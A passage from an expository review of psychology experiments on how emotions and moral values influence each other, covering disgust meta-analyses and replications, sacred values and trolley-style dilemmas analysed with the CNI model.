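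Sympathy and affection may have influenced the students' values, although Cheung had set out to arouse a different feeling. Students who remembered a death reported much more sympathy and affection than the control group, 3.16 against 1.66 on a five-point scale, while those who remembered a failure reported no more than the control group. A statistical analysis suggested that these feelings accounted for part of the memory's effect on both self-transcendence and self-enhancement. If so, the important emotion was closer to the nurse's compassion for her friend than to sadness. However, the estimate for self-transcendence was only just distinguishable from zero, and the students rated their feelings after their values. Those who had just described themselves as caring for others may therefore have remembered feeling more sympathetic.

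Cheung also points out that sadness about a failure left values unchanged, while shame about a poor performance lowered self-transcendence among pro-self students. If similar memories have different effects when the emotion differs, the emotion must contribute something. But the sadness experiments never separated pro-self from pro-social students, so nobody knows whether sadness about failure would also have lowered self-transcendence among the pro-self ones.

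Cheung's control group wrote about an ordinary school day, which involved neither death nor sadness, so the study could not separate their effects. To do that, a researcher could have one group relive a death in detail, a second write a detached factual account of one, and a third listen to sad music unrelated to death. Feeling would be necessary if only the first group changed their ratings, but not if the factual account worked as well.

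The experiments are evidence against the idea that sadness of any kind makes people care more about others, because sadness about a failure had no such effect.

### Awe and being reminded of a value

Psychologists at the University of Bath doubt that brief emotions have much effect on how important people consider their values. Some earlier researchers had tried to change that importance by briefly inducing awe, but the Bath team argues that subtle cues in a situation are unlikely to produce more than fleeting changes. In four experiments on awe, presented in 2025, the team instead measured which values people were thinking of.

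Across 1,440 participants, awe brought universalism, stimulation, humility, achievement and hedonism to mind more than a control experience did, and it brought conformity to mind less. The values that came to mind helped explain why participants then felt inspired to act on them, and why awe made people look beyond themselves and want to live in keeping with their true selves. In two of the experiments, with 477 participants, awe at nature brought somewhat different values to mind than awe at other people did.

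This pattern differs from the one Cheung found after memories of a death. Awe brought both universalism and achievement to mind, although they are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. A person can think of two opposed values at once, even though she cannot rank each above the other. The nurse, for example, might think about honesty all evening without ranking it any higher than before.

Cheung's students may likewise have given different ratings because of what was on their minds, not because what they cared about had lastingly changed. They filled in the questionnaire straight after writing, so the experiments cannot show whether the difference outlasted the session.

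But the Bath team did not measure importance, so it did not test its own doubt. A brief change could still matter a great deal. The nurse has only a few seconds to answer her friend, so if compassion made kindness more important to her for even a minute, that would be long enough to affect her answer.

### From values to feelings

Evidence that values influence emotions comes from a wider range of people than evidence that emotions influence values, though the effects are small. In Conte and colleagues' experiments, students who cared more about nature generally reacted more strongly to pictures of it. The researchers repeated the work with 270 French adults, chosen to resemble the national population in age, income and education, and investigated why the link arises.

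For each picture, participants rated how strong their emotion was. To measure primary appraisal, they rated how far the picture showed something that was important to them, touched on their goals or could affect their well-being. To measure secondary appraisal, they rated how far they were responsible for the situation and could influence or improve it.

Primary appraisal predicted emotion better than secondary appraisal did. Among the French adults, each one-standard-deviation increase in primary appraisal was associated with an emotion 0.45 standard deviations stronger, compared with 0.19 for secondary appraisal. Primary appraisal statistically accounted for 44% of the extra link between caring about nature and reacting strongly to pleasant pictures of it. This supports the idea that people who value nature feel more when they look at a landscape because they see more at stake in it. With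 appraisals held constant, the link between values and reactions to nature pictures was small, between 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations in the student and adult samples.

The details were less consistent. Among the adults, those who cared more about nature reacted more strongly to all unpleasant pictures, of dirty rooms as well as polluted beaches, so the link was not specific to nature. Primary appraisal explained reactions to pleasant nature pictures among the adults but not among the students. Participants also rated their appraisals and emotions in the same sitting, so a strong feeling may have led them to rate a picture as important.

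Conte and colleagues measured the adults' values two weeks before showing them the pictures, and the students' values about twelve weeks before in the experiment that included appraisals. The emotions the pictures aroused therefore cannot have produced the value ratings. But the researchers did not change anybody's values, so often being moved by nature in childhood might have led people both to value it and to react strongly to it.

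Values may also affect which emotions people have. Conte, Brosch and Hahnel (2023), in *Initial evidence for a systematic link between core values and emotional experiences*, looked at situations that involve the environment. People for whom self-transcendence values were more central tended to feel emotions about their relationship with others. Self-enhancement values went with positive emotions of that kind, and also with positive emotions about one's own needs and status. (Cross-cultural surveys link values to the emotions that people want to feel as well.)

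The nurse's compassion, then, is partly a product of the priorities she already had. A colleague who cared less about kindness would see less at stake in the friend's grief and feel less compassion. If the nurse then chose kindness over honesty, her compassion might be how a priority she already had influenced her choice.

All these experiments compare different people, but in a small online experiment at the University of Gothenburg, 54 students imagined how they would feel as their own access to a value changed. They rated their feelings at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% access to a value such as security. Half saw each value by itself. The other half also saw how much access to the opposite value they would have left, for example 75% courage with 25% security.

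When students saw a value by itself, more was better. When they saw the trade-off, they felt best somewhere in the middle. The researchers described this with a formula:

positive feeling = a + b × (1 − |access − ideal point|)

Here access and the ideal point run from 0 to 1, *a* is a baseline and *b* sets how quickly the feeling fades as a person moves away from her ideal. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 6 and a person's ideal is 0.6 for courage, which leaves 0.4 for security. She would rate her ideal mixture 7. She would rate both complete courage and a courage level of 0.2 at 4.6.

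The balance between two values at which students expected the strongest positive feelings often differed from the one at which they expected the weakest negative feelings. For security and courage, they expected to feel most positive with somewhat more security and least negative with somewhat more courage. The same person might therefore choose differently depending on whether she was seeking pleasant feelings or avoiding unpleasant ones, even if her view of how important security is stayed the same. However, the students only imagined their feelings, and such predictions may be wrong.

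### Putting a price on a sacred value

The Gothenburg formula assumes that people will accept some mixture of two values, but people say they won't accept one for certain values. In a definition quoted in Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues call a value sacred if a moral community treats it as having infinite or transcendent importance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious, and *Omission and Compromise* gives human life, rights and health as examples. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and something secular, such as money, while a tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

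*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five studies of how people react to such forbidden comparisons. When a trade-off put a price on a sacred value, participants responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", which means doing or intending something to reaffirm one's commitment to the value. Two of the studies examined how people react to using statistics about racial groups to make decisions. The participants most committed to racial equality were the least willing to use the statistics and the angriest at people who did.

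In that last result, values seem to have produced emotion. The egalitarians held their priority before anyone made them angry, and their anger reflected it. It is harder to tell whether outrage also helps maintain the priority by making people refuse an offer they would otherwise consider.

In the weighing model, if the nurse gives her friend's privacy infinite weight, no sum of money can outweigh it, and she does not need outrage to refuse a newspaper's offer of £500 for the story of the brother's last night. If the weight is merely high, a large enough sum would tempt her, and outrage might protect the value by stopping her from doing the calculation.

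People's choices suggest that the weight is often not infinite. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a trade they would otherwise have found outrageous if someone describes it as routine or tragic. The nurse might let a hospital use the case in a paid training course if the fee went towards treating other patients. She would still be trading privacy for money, but she would see it as a choice between two good causes. In the terms used earlier, her appraisal would have changed, but privacy need not matter any less to her than it did when she sent the journalist away.

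The Israeli-Palestinian conflict provides a harder test because people have died for the values at stake. In experiments that Jeremy Ginges and colleagues reported in 2007, Israelis and Palestinians judged hypothetical peace deals that required concessions on issues some of them held sacred. Among those participants, adding a material benefit to a deal increased violent opposition to it. A symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred, reduced that opposition.

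This result is difficult to explain with fixed weights and fixed appraisals. Adding a benefit should make a deal more attractive if the benefit has any positive weight, and make no difference if it has none. To make the deal worse, the money must have changed how people saw it, perhaps by making it look like a bribe, or made them angry enough to reject whatever was offered. The symbolic concession points towards the first explanation, since it had little material worth and could help mainly by changing what the deal meant. Neither explanation requires the sacred value to have become more important. The participants were judging imaginary deals, so their answers about violence don't show what they would have done.

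Later work on armed conflict draws similar conclusions. *What Sustains Wars* warns that programmes that try to buy off committed fighters could backfire. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, researchers scanned the brains of supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group associated with al-Qaeda, while they decided how much they would sacrifice for various values. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, was less active when the value was sacred. The researchers take this as a sign that such choices depend less on weighing costs and benefits.

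*The price of your soul* describes the alternative to such weighing as a rule by which the person asks whether an act is right or wrong and ignores its consequences. If sacred values work this way, people have little need of outrage to protect them, because they are not tempted to give them up. But lower activity in one brain region is indirect evidence about how people think. The study also did not test what outrage contributes, since it compared kinds of value rather than angry and calm participants.

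Tetlock and colleagues think outrage mainly protects the person who expresses it. They argue that people express outrage to keep a forbidden thought from contaminating their private sense of themselves and their public reputation. A nurse who shouts at a journalist for offering to buy secrets shows herself and her colleagues that she is not the kind of person who sells them. She could get this benefit even if she would never have taken the money.

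On the evidence so far, it is safer to treat outrage as an expression of how highly people rank a value than as what stops them from trading it away. Tetlock's finding about redescribed trades is compatible with both views. Redescribing a trade may remove the outrage that was preventing it, or it may persuade people that nothing sacred is for sale, leaving them no reason to be angry or to refuse. An experimenter could test these explanations by weakening the outrage without changing the offer. For example, she could give participants a harmless pill and tell half of them that it causes agitation, so that they blame the pill for some of what they feel. If those participants accepted more offers than the rest, outrage would have been helping to prevent the trades. If they were less angry but refused just as often, outrage would only have been expressing the value's priority.

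## Experiments on disgust and the severity of moral judgement

Disgust is the emotion that psychologists have most often tried to separate from the thoughts that usually come with it. Unlike anger, it often arises when nobody has done anything wrong, as with a foul smell. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, see this as the main advantage of studying disgust.

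### Hypnosis, foul smells and a bitter drink

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the first experiments on incidental disgust and moral judgement in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained the word. They rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared. In the second experiment, participants who felt the hypnotic disgust also judged behaviour that was not a moral offence more harshly.

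In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues reported four experiments with simpler methods. They released a foul smell from a novelty spray, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to write about something disgusting, or showed them a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a filthy toilet for his drugs. The smell made participants' moral judgements harsher. The other three methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

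Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported the most striking result in 2011. They gave 57 people Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate the wrongness of six acts. They excluded three people who guessed the hypothesis. Among the rest, those who drank the bitters judged the acts much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22). Among the 19 political conservatives, the difference between the bitters group and the other two groups was 2.21 standard deviations.

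Landy and Goodwin later calculated an effect size for each experiment, averaged over all its participants.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first | Hypnosis | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second | Hypnosis | 63 | 0.25 |
| Schnall's group, first | Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Schnall's group, second | Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Schnall's group, third | Written memory | 69 | 0.04 |
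| Schnall's group, fourth | Film scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Eskine's group | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The filthy desk and the written memory made little difference to the judgements of participants as a whole, so the evidence that they have an effect comes from the subgroup who attend to their bodies. Other researchers found the effect only in people with poor control of their attention, or only in those who have trouble telling their emotions apart. Some of these patterns may be real, but a researcher who can look for an effect in several subgroups has several chances of finding one by luck.

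Schnall's group also described a pilot study in which putting their arms into a slimy substance had no effect on people's judgements. The researchers suggested that the source of the disgust was so obvious that participants discounted the feeling, as Norbert Schwarz's theory of feelings as information would predict. Landy and Goodwin object that nobody has specified how much disgust is too much. Without such a limit, researchers could use the same explanation to dismiss almost any null result.

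### Fifty experiments combined

By 2014 attempts to repeat the early findings had begun to fail. In another experiment from 2008, Schnall and two colleagues had shown 43 people the *Trainspotting* scene and found that those who then washed their hands judged wrongdoing less harshly (d = 0.85). David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the experiment with 126 people and found no difference (d = −0.02). Schnall replied that the new study had a ceiling effect, meaning that so many participants had chosen the most extreme ratings that they had no room to be harsher. Yarkoni (2014), in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, rejected that explanation.

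Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis covered 50 experiments, 31 published and 19 unpublished, that aroused incidental disgust before or during a moral task. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). This effect accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. In most of the experiments, researchers checked that their methods aroused disgust, so a failure to arouse it cannot explain why the average effect is so small.

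The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, although this difference was only marginally significant. Among the published experiments, effects also tended to be larger in the small ones than in the big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a method called trim-and-fill. If journals published everything, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. When too many fall on the high side, the method adds imaginary studies on the low side to balance them. Adding ten studies to the published ones lowered the estimate from 0.17 to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

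The corrected figure depends on the assumption that the imbalance comes from missing studies. Landy and Goodwin also chose a version of the method that generally adds more studies and so makes a larger correction. But the 19 unpublished experiments' average of 0.03 supports much the same conclusion without that assumption.

The effect of disgust alone could be smaller still, because many of the methods also give people something to disapprove of. Viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict, participants at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and people shown disgusting photographs without warning may think this unfair. Their disapproval may then make them judge a thief more harshly. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound. They calculate that an experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting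 an effect of that size, many times more than any of the early experiments had.

### The reply, and a larger test of the bitter drink

The original team, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, disagreed in a 2015 reply titled *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. According to *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020), the team proposed that tastes and smells are especially powerful sources of disgust, and that disgust affects moral judgement more in people who do not connect its source with the judgements they are making. Landy and Goodwin defended their reading in a rejoinder, *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

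The meta-analysis gave some support to the point about tastes and smells. When Landy and Goodwin counted each study once, the average effect was 0.50 for tastes and smells, compared with 0.15 for things people saw and 0.08 for things they imagined or remembered. But the first bitter-drink and foul-smell experiments raised the taste and smell average considerably. The largest experiment with a taste or smell, which was unpublished and had 323 participants, found a small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.18).

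Ghelfi and colleagues gave the bitter drink a larger test by combining 11 replications from universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants in all. Each laboratory registered its plan before collecting data, and the analysis included all results, positive or not. Experimenters told participants that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. Each participant swallowed a dose of Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water in one go, judged three acts, then took a second dose and judged three more. The acts included eating one's own dead dog, shoplifting and taking bribes.

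People found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 for disgust on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the punch and 1.4 for the water. But their moral ratings hardly differed. On a scale from 0 to 100, these averaged 70.7 after the bitters, 71.3 after the punch and 68.9 after the water. There was plenty of room for harsher ratings, so a ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the similarity.

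The bitter drink had an estimated effect of g = 0.10 compared with water (interval −0.06 to 0.26) and g = −0.05 compared with punch (interval −0.19 to 0.09). The original experiment had only a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, so it could not have measured effects this small.

One analysis gave the original claim more support. When Ghelfi and colleagues modelled individual participants and took account of their politics, ratings were 3.3 points higher after the bitter drink than after water, a statistically significant difference. The difference was larger among people who had no idea what the study was about, with estimated averages of 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water. This fits the argument that disgust has more influence on people who do not connect it with their judgements. However, the average in the same group was 72.2 after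 sweet punch, which few people found disgusting, so disgust is a poor explanation of the difference from water. Having any flavoured drink might matter slightly, or the people given water might have been a little more lenient by chance.

Conservatives were not clearly more affected either. The comparison included only 142 conservatives, so the estimates are very uncertain, but the original claim was based on just 19. Ghelfi and colleagues did not test whether people who attend closely to their bodies are more susceptible, but they cite a 2016 replication by Johnson's group that found no sign of this.

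This was a test of taste, so its null result does not rule out an effect from other methods. The evidence on written memories is weaker. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated a Japanese experiment that had found a large effect on moral judgement (d = 0.88 by their calculation). They asked half of their 498 online participants to spend six minutes describing something that had made them feel sick. The effects on moral judgement were between −0.05 and 0.03. But this group reported no more disgust at the end of the study than the control group did, so the result is little evidence about how disgust affects moral judgement.

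### Why a newer average is higher

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, reached a more favourable conclusion from two meta-analyses. In the first, which covered 78 studies with 10,617 participants, wrongdoing elicited disgust (g = 0.55). Sexual offences had a stronger effect than social ones, and the effect in Asian samples was small and not statistically significant.

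English speakers often say "disgusted" when they mean angry, so self-reports alone would leave some doubt about whether wrongdoing arouses disgust. But Salvo and colleagues found no significant difference between the results from self-reports and those from measures of bodily reactions, behaviour or associations. Landy and Goodwin describe experiments in which people who had read about a wrong were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift. The main limitation is that the experiments compared wrongdoing with something neutral, so they show that wrongdoing arouses disgust, but not that it arouses more disgust than anger.

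The second meta-analysis tested whether disgust makes moral judgements and attitudes harsher. It included 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found an average effect of 0.40, nearly four times Landy and Goodwin's figure. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of studies.

Of the 101 studies, 49 were correlational. Many of these measured how easily people are disgusted in general and compared that with their moral attitudes. If wrongdoing elicits disgust, as the first meta-analysis found, the two will be correlated even when disgust has no effect on judgement. Landy and Goodwin excluded such studies. Salvo and colleagues report a lower average, 0.30, for the 61 studies of temporary disgust, but at least nine of those must have been correlational. Salvo and colleagues also counted a wider range of outcomes, including political orientation, religiosity and attitudes to other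 groups.

Salvo and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed work in English. Landy and Goodwin's average was higher for published experiments than overall, but at 0.17 it was still well below 0.30. Salvo and colleagues do not list the bitter-drink replication, although it appeared in 2020, more than a year before their search ended. When a study had several control groups, they used the most neutral one. In the bitter-drink replication, they would have compared the bitters with water and ignored the punch, which had just as much effect as the bitters.

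Salvo and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, so they did not correct for it. But they tested whether smaller studies had larger effects, and the mixture of designs could have hidden that pattern. Studies of people's general tendency to feel disgust averaged about 280 participants and an effect of 0.54, while those of temporary disgust averaged about 115 participants and an effect of 0.30. The large effects in the larger studies could have offset exaggerated effects in the small experiments.

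The averages for groups of studies are more informative than the overall figure because results varied so much. Disgust that was not directed at anyone had no detectable effect on judgements of other people (g = −0.03 in eight studies), while disgust directed at other people was associated with much harsher judgements of them (g = 0.68 in 12 studies). The difference was only marginally significant after the researchers removed outliers. Still, it is what we would expect if Landy and Goodwin were right that disapproval of a person, rather than the feeling of disgust itself, produced some of the early findings.

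The 2015 estimate of the effect of incidental disgust is more trustworthy than the 2025 one because it draws only on experiments and includes both unpublished results and an attempted correction for missing ones. The bitter-drink replication is even better evidence on its narrower question because its laboratories committed to a plan in advance. The 2015 estimate and the replication together suggest an effect of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and possibly none. A tenth of a standard deviation is less than two points on the replication's 100-point scale.

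### Harsher ratings and the ranking of values

Even a large effect would not have shown that disgust changes people's priorities. If a foul smell led a participant to rate eating a dead pet and shoplifting each five points more wrong, purity would matter no more to her relative to property than before.

When Landy and Goodwin combined the evidence, disgust affected judgements of purity offences about as much as judgements of other offences. This makes it less plausible that disgust changes people's priorities among values, and it is also a problem for the idea that each emotion governs its own moral domain. Some experiments did find an effect only on judgements of purity. In one, the sound of vomiting made people harsher only about purity offences, while an irritating noise made them harsher about harm and unfairness.

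If emotion works like a volume control on moral judgement, disgust should not change how people judge harmless acts. In the 13 studies that included such acts, disgust made ratings harsher by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But the unpublished studies showed no significant effect, and the same confounds apply as before, so this is only weak evidence against the volume explanation.

A few experiments tested how people choose when two things they care about conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Refusing £2 out of £10 punishes an unfair partner but costs the refuser £2. In one experiment, people who had seen disgusting pictures refused more unfair offers than a control group did, but only when they thought their partner was human. This counts against the explanation that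 disgust simply makes people reject anything. The pictures may have made fairness matter more relative to money, or made an unfair offer seem more insulting.

These games produced some of the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's collection, up to 1.44 standard deviations, but in groups of only 30 to 74 people. Without the three experiments on such games, the overall average effect falls from 0.11 to 0.08. Schnall has since taken a broader view of disgust. Her laboratory's page, the University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality*, describes it as a response that protects valuable resources, above all a person's own body, and makes people more conservative in decisions about resources, including in economic games. On that view, disgust could change what people do with money without changing how much they value fairness.

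The weak results for incidental disgust are also not evidence against an effect of integral disgust, which people feel at the act they are judging. A nurse who sees a colleague mock a dying patient is disgusted by the mockery. Her disgust may keep her attention on what the colleague did, and she does not have to mistake her reaction to a smell for a moral one. Landy and Goodwin accept that feelings other than the ones experimenters induced could drive much of moral judgement.

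In 2011, Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman studied integral disgust in a moral conflict. Their participants read about people who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would cause less harm predicted their verdicts better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy did. This counts against the view that the stronger feeling settles such cases, with disgust leading people to reject the incest and sympathy leading them to accept it. However, the study did not vary those feelings, and participants may have adjusted their beliefs about harm to fit a verdict they had already reached.

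## Experiments on anger, fear, sadness, compassion and amusement

Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman's stories about incest set a taboo against a better outcome, and much of the research on other emotions uses the same kind of conflict. In a sacrificial dilemma, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge, harming one person would save several others. These dilemmas come closer to testing priorities than ratings of a single wrong do, because no answer both spares the one person and saves the others.

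### Comedy before the footbridge

Valdesolo and DeSteno, in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006), showed 79 people five minutes of either the American comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked them whether pushing the stranger was appropriate. Ten of the 41 who watched the comedy said yes, compared with 3 of the 38 who watched the documentary. The researchers proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death causes a flash of aversion, which a good mood weakens.

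This result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer person in the comedy group had accepted pushing. As the researchers predicted, comedy made no difference when the bystander only had to throw a switch. But 38 of 40 people accepted throwing the switch after the documentary, so a good mood could hardly have increased the number.

A later experiment cast doubt on this explanation. Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer (2011), in *Divergent effects of different positive emotions on moral judgment*, compared mirth with elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone act with great goodness. Mirth made people more willing to accept breaking a moral rule, while elevation made them less willing. Both feelings are pleasant, so a good mood alone cannot explain the difference. The comedy and stories used to evoke these feelings could have influenced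 the answers through the thoughts they prompted. Comedy often treats serious things lightly, which might make a death on the track seem less grave, while stories of great goodness bring moral ideals to mind.

In 2013 Bernhard Pastötter and colleagues found that the effect of mood on answers to the footbridge problem depended on whether the question presented a decision to act or a decision to stay passive. Mood may affect how readily people go along with whatever the question proposes. If a good mood simply made the stranger's life count for less, its effect should not depend on the wording.

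Unpleasant emotions can also have opposite effects. In 2012 Giuseppe Ugazio, Claus Lamm and Tania Singer found that anger made people more accepting of harmful acts in sacrificial dilemmas, while disgust made them less accepting. They attributed the difference to anger pushing people towards action and disgust making them withdraw. On that account, the emotions changed how participants tended to respond without changing their values, but standard sacrificial dilemmas cannot show whether that is right.

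### What the usual score leaves unclear

A person who accepts pushing the stranger may care more about the five lives or less about the rule against killing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that the standard score cannot distinguish these two motives, because accepting one option means rejecting the other. The score also mixes moral views with willingness to act. Pushing requires action and obeying the rule does not, so a person who dislikes interfering in anything looks like a firm believer in rules.

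Changing a dilemma so that following the moral rule requires an action helps distinguish adherence to the rule from a preference for doing nothing. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues built this change into the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

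Participants answer several dilemmas, each in four versions. In one dilemma, a student volunteer at a hospital in a developing country has a contagious virus. In two versions, the hospital's director can give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her, because she has an immune deficiency. In the other two, the virus will kill her unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

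The model then describes each answer in up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. The participant acts if the benefits outweigh the costs and otherwise does not.
2. If the answer does not follow the consequences, it follows the norm with probability N. The participant refuses to kill the student and agrees to save her.
3. If the answer follows neither, the participant does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

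Take the version in which the fatal drug would stop a deadly virus. A participant can arrive at giving the drug in two ways. The first is to follow the consequences, which has probability C. The second is to follow neither the consequences nor the norm, which has probability (1 − C) × (1 − N), and then to favour action, which has probability 1 − I. Adding the two gives:

probability of giving the drug = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

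If C is 0.20, N is 0.25 and I is 0.50, the probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.50. The same reasoning gives a formula for each of the other versions. The table shows the percentage of participants who would act at these starting values and after three different changes.

| What the director could do | Starting values | N falls to 0.125 | I falls to 0.42 | C rises to 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
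| Give the fatal drug to stop a deadly virus | 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Give the fatal drug to stop a virus that causes cramps | 30% | 35% | 35% | 27% |
| Send the student home, at the risk of spreading cramps | 70% | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Send the student home, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | 50% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

The first row has the structure of the footbridge problem, and all three changes raise its percentage by the same five points. An experimenter who used only that version could not tell whether an emotion had weakened the rule, made people more willing to act or made outcomes matter more. The three changes affect the other rows differently. Researchers find the values of C, N and I that best reproduce the observed percentages. To test whether an emotion changed N, they force N to be equal in the emotional and neutral groups and check whether the model then fits significantly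 worse.

A change in I is a change of response tendency. A fall in N with no change in C comes closest in this model to a change of weight, since the rule then counts for less against the outcome. A rise in C alone could be a change of weight in favour of outcomes. However, Gawronski and Ng stress that the three numbers describe patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. N would also fall if an emotion made the student's death seem less terrible, which would be a change of appraisal. The model can therefore be used to rule out a mere reluctance to act, but not to distinguish a change of weight from a change of appraisal.

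Critics have raised other difficulties. Some participants do not see the costs, benefits and norms in the dilemmas as the researchers do. The order of the steps is arbitrary, because a model that puts norms before consequences fits the data equally well. However, the original findings held up when the researchers reversed those two steps. The model also assumes that a rule against killing and a rule requiring rescue are equally strong, but many studies suggest they are not.

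A newer method, the CAN algorithm, avoids the problem of order by subtracting percentages. Its score for norms is the average rate of acting when the norm requires action minus the average rate when the norm forbids it. With the starting values in the table, this score is 60 − 40 = 20 points. In the last column, where only C has changed, it is 59 − 41 = 18. Researchers who use this method therefore have to control statistically for the other two scores.

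### What different emotions change

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, used the CNI model to test how happiness, sadness and anger affect sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and general preference for inaction. They ran two experiments on each emotion, playing either emotional or neutral music to a total of 727 American students. Happiness reduced sensitivity to moral norms without affecting the other two measures. Sadness and anger had no significant effect on any of the three.

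Other researchers have since tested more emotions and other ways of arousing them.

| Emotion | How researchers aroused it | Participants | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Music | 248 | N lower |
| Sadness | Music | 239 | None |
| Anger | Music | 240 | None |
| Envy | Writing about a competitive situation | 164 | N lower |
| Guilt | Writing about a personal memory | 170 | N higher |
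| Sadness | News report on an earthquake, with music | 130 | C higher |
| Fear | Footage of an earthquake, with music | 128 | I higher |

The result for happiness partly supports Valdesolo and DeSteno, since it shows that people can accept more harm after a pleasant induction even without jokes. But it does not fit their idea that a good mood weakens an aversion to causing harm. That aversion should make people reluctant to give the fatal drug, but it gives them no reason to take the student out of quarantine to save her. Happy participants were less inclined to follow the norm in both kinds of case. Gawronski and Ng suggest that happiness instead reduces the unpleasant feeling of breaking a moral rule, whether by killing someone or by failing to save them.

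In the experiments with the CNI model, happiness and envy are the emotions most likely to have reduced the weight participants gave to moral norms, and guilt is the one most likely to have increased it. Happiness is pleasant while envy and guilt are not, so valence does not predict the direction of the change. The guilt result has the same weakness as Cheung's experiments on values, because students who write about their guilt are also thinking about a rule they broke.

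The last two rows come from *Effects of Sadness and Fear on Moral Judgments in Public Emergency Events* (Zheng, Qin and Zhao, 2024). Zheng, Qin and Zhao suspected that music alone had been too weak to make people sad, so they showed students at Wuhan University news of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake and kept sad music playing while the students judged 24 dilemmas. A control group watched a report about Covid-19 cases and heard neutral music. C was 0.42 in the sad group and 0.31 in the control group. With the group averages for all three numbers, the formula implies that 68% of the sad group would accept a harmful act that saved more people, compared with 60% of the control group.

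Frightening footage instead raised I from 0.48 to 0.58. According to the model, frightened students were between three and nine percentage points less likely to act in every version. This looks like simply a change in response tendency. If researchers had used only the footbridge problem, they might have concluded that fear strengthens moral rules. In a separate experiment with 78 Chinese students, acute stress also increased the preference for inaction, but it raised sensitivity to norms too.

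The disagreement about sadness is unresolved. Stronger material may explain why Zheng and colleagues found an effect where Gawronski and colleagues did not, but even the sad students in Wuhan rated their sadness at only 3.14 on a seven-point scale. The sad and control groups also watched reports about different disasters, and some of the dilemmas are about epidemics, so news of Covid-19 could have influenced the control group's answers.

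The effect of anger is similarly uncertain. Ugazio, Lamm and Singer found that it made people more accepting of harmful action, while Gawronski and colleagues found no effect. If the urge to act explains the earlier result, anger should lower I. But a null result on I is fairly weak evidence, because I is the least reliable of the three measures. When the same people answered the dilemmas a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.41 for I, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N.

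Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the CNI model, with 16,532 participants, and calculated average effects wherever two or more papers provided at least four results. No emotion met that standard, so each of these findings depends on one or two experiments.

Their review also found that people are less sensitive to norms when they say what they would do than when they judge whether an act is acceptable (r = −0.15), and more inclined to do nothing (r = 0.22). The experiments on happiness, envy and guilt asked for judgements, so they don't show that the same emotions would change a decision.

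### Anger and fear outside dilemmas

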